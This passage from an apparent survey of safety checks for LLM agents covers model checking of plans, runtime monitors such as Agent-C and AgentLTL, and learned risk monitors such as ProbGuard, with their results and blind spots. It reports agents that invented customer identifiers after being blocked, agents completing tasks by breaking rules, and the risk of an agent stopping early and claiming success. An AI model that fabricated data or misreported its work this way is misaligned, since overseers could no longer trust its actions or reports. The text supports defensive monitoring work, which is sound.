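A plan with 1,000 steps and no branches has about 1,000 states, which any model checker can handle. The number grows exponentially when the plan has many branches and the model has to record which way each one went. Twenty such branches in a row can give 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of facts. Dantas and colleagues therefore seem to generalize too far when they conclude that plans with hundreds of actions, which are common in software engineering, still can't be checked exhaustively because the number of states grows exponentially with length.

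If a plan has no branches and the effects of its actions are known, simulating it once is enough. *GAVEL* (2026) does this for long robot tasks, using a graph of objects and their relations. When a simulated step fails, the program tries an obvious repair before querying the language model again. For example, if the robot tries to pick up something out of reach, the program adds a step that moves the robot closer. This takes much less computation than model checking, but it covers only the outcomes that the graph predicts.

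A more basic difficulty with long tasks is that the agent often has no complete plan to check. A programming agent can't decide how to fix a fault until it has read the code and seen which tests fail. It might write a new plan at each stage, but then each plan needs its own check, and no single check covers the whole task.

### Checking each action as it happens

In runtime enforcement, which does not require a plan, a program examines each tool call before it takes effect and can block it. In AgentSpec, for example, an engineer writes rules that link an event to a response, such as blocking the action. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and that each rule took only milliseconds to evaluate.

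*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls and to stored data. One rule lets a customer-service agent read an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C gives the rule, the run so far and the proposed call to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true. If the call would break the rule, the language model has to generate a different call.

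On customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across a group of open-weight models, compliance averaged 38% without safeguards, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues designed both Agent-C and the comparison, so the exact gap between the two tools warrants some caution. The 100% figures measure compliance with the rules as written, and those rules may be wrong.

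Agent-C also increased the share of completed tasks, from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Only tasks completed within the rules counted, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed by breaking a rule.

Dantas and colleagues reported far worse results on similar tasks. Their safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by two smaller open-weight models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents often made up customer identifiers and tried again. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different language models and safeguards. Agent-C plausibly benefits from making the language model produce an acceptable call instead of only refusing the bad one, and from comparing identifiers with the shop's own records.

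Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, also found that the monitor's response to a violation matters. They monitored seven language models on tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls. In one version, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and explained why, but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst results of the three set-ups for four models, because the agents had no chance to recover.

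A monitor can't enforce every rule this way. If a rule requires the agent to close every ticket eventually, an unfinished run can't violate it, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends. An engineer can often work around this by treating "finish" as another action and blocking it while any ticket is open. The agent might then never finish, but it can't stop early and report success.

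### Estimating risk from recorded runs

A monitor that blocks only the forbidden step may act too late. A car that is about to collide needs a warning while it can still brake. ProbGuard gives such warnings by learning a Markov chain from recorded runs. The procedure is easy to follow for the restart agent:

1. Reduce each recorded moment to a state, such as *waiting*.
2. Count the transitions. Suppose the records contain 400 minutes of waiting, of which 120 ended in an approval, 40 in a timeout and 240 in more waiting.
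3. Divide to get the probabilities, which are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.
4. Calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state, as in a check of a PCTL formula. For an unapproved restart, it is 25%.
5. During a new run, identify the current state and raise an alarm if its risk exceeds a chosen limit.

In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. Dantas and colleagues report these figures but rate the evidence for the driving result as very weak because it comes from a single study.

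While the agent runs, AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with added choices between actions. It repeatedly checks the latest version of this model against numerical requirements.

Any model learned from past runs can become wrong when behaviour changes, for example after an update to the language model or a change of staff. If approvals now arrive with probability 0.1 per minute instead of 0.3, the true risk of an unapproved restart is 50%, but a chain learned from the old records still gives 25%. Learning during the run corrects this only slowly if old and new observations count equally. After another 100 minutes of waiting at the new rates, the combined records would give a risk of about 28%. Discarding old records makes the estimate react faster but bases it on less data.

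ProbGuard derives bounds on its accuracy from the number of recorded runs. Such bounds normally assume that new runs come from the same source as the old ones, so they don't cover a change in behaviour. ProbGuard's alarms can themselves cause such a change if people or agents respond to them.

A Markov chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A language model reads the whole conversation, so it may behave differently after the message "not now" than after silence, even if both count as *waiting*. Splitting *waiting* into two states fixes this example but requires more data. A rare event may also never appear in the records, in which case it gets a probability of zero unless the engineer corrects for it.

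### Combining checks before and during a run

Checking beforehand covers branches that may never come up in testing, and it stops a bad plan before the agent has done half of it. Checking during the run works without a plan and can use real values. Different rules therefore belong in different places:

| Requirement | When to check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before the agent looks up the policy | Before the run if there is a plan, and at each refund | It depends only on the order of calls |
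| Refunds go to the original payment method | During the run | The payment method is in the shop's records |
| Every ticket is eventually closed | Before the run if there is a plan, otherwise when the agent tries to finish | An unfinished run can't break the rule |
| The agent can always hand the case to a person | Before the run | It concerns runs that may never happen |

CaMeL and CaMeLoT already work together in this way. CaMeLoT rejects plans with an unsafe order of steps, and CaMeL checks the actual values as the plan runs. CaMeLoT's check still applies at run time because CaMeL executes exactly the plan CaMeLoT examined. Nikolaou and colleagues contrast this with TraceFix, which model-checks a protocol for several agents and turns it into written instructions for them. A language model may not follow its instructions, so TraceFix also needs a monitor.

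Model checking can also find conflicts between the runtime rules. Suppose one rule allows refunds only to the original card, and another forbids the agent to close a case before it has paid the refund. Both are reasonable, but if the customer has cancelled the card, the agent can neither pay nor close the case. A monitor would enforce both rules and leave the customer waiting. If the engineer includes the rules and the possibility of a cancelled card in a small model, the formula AG EF *closed* fails, revealing the problem before any customer encounters it.
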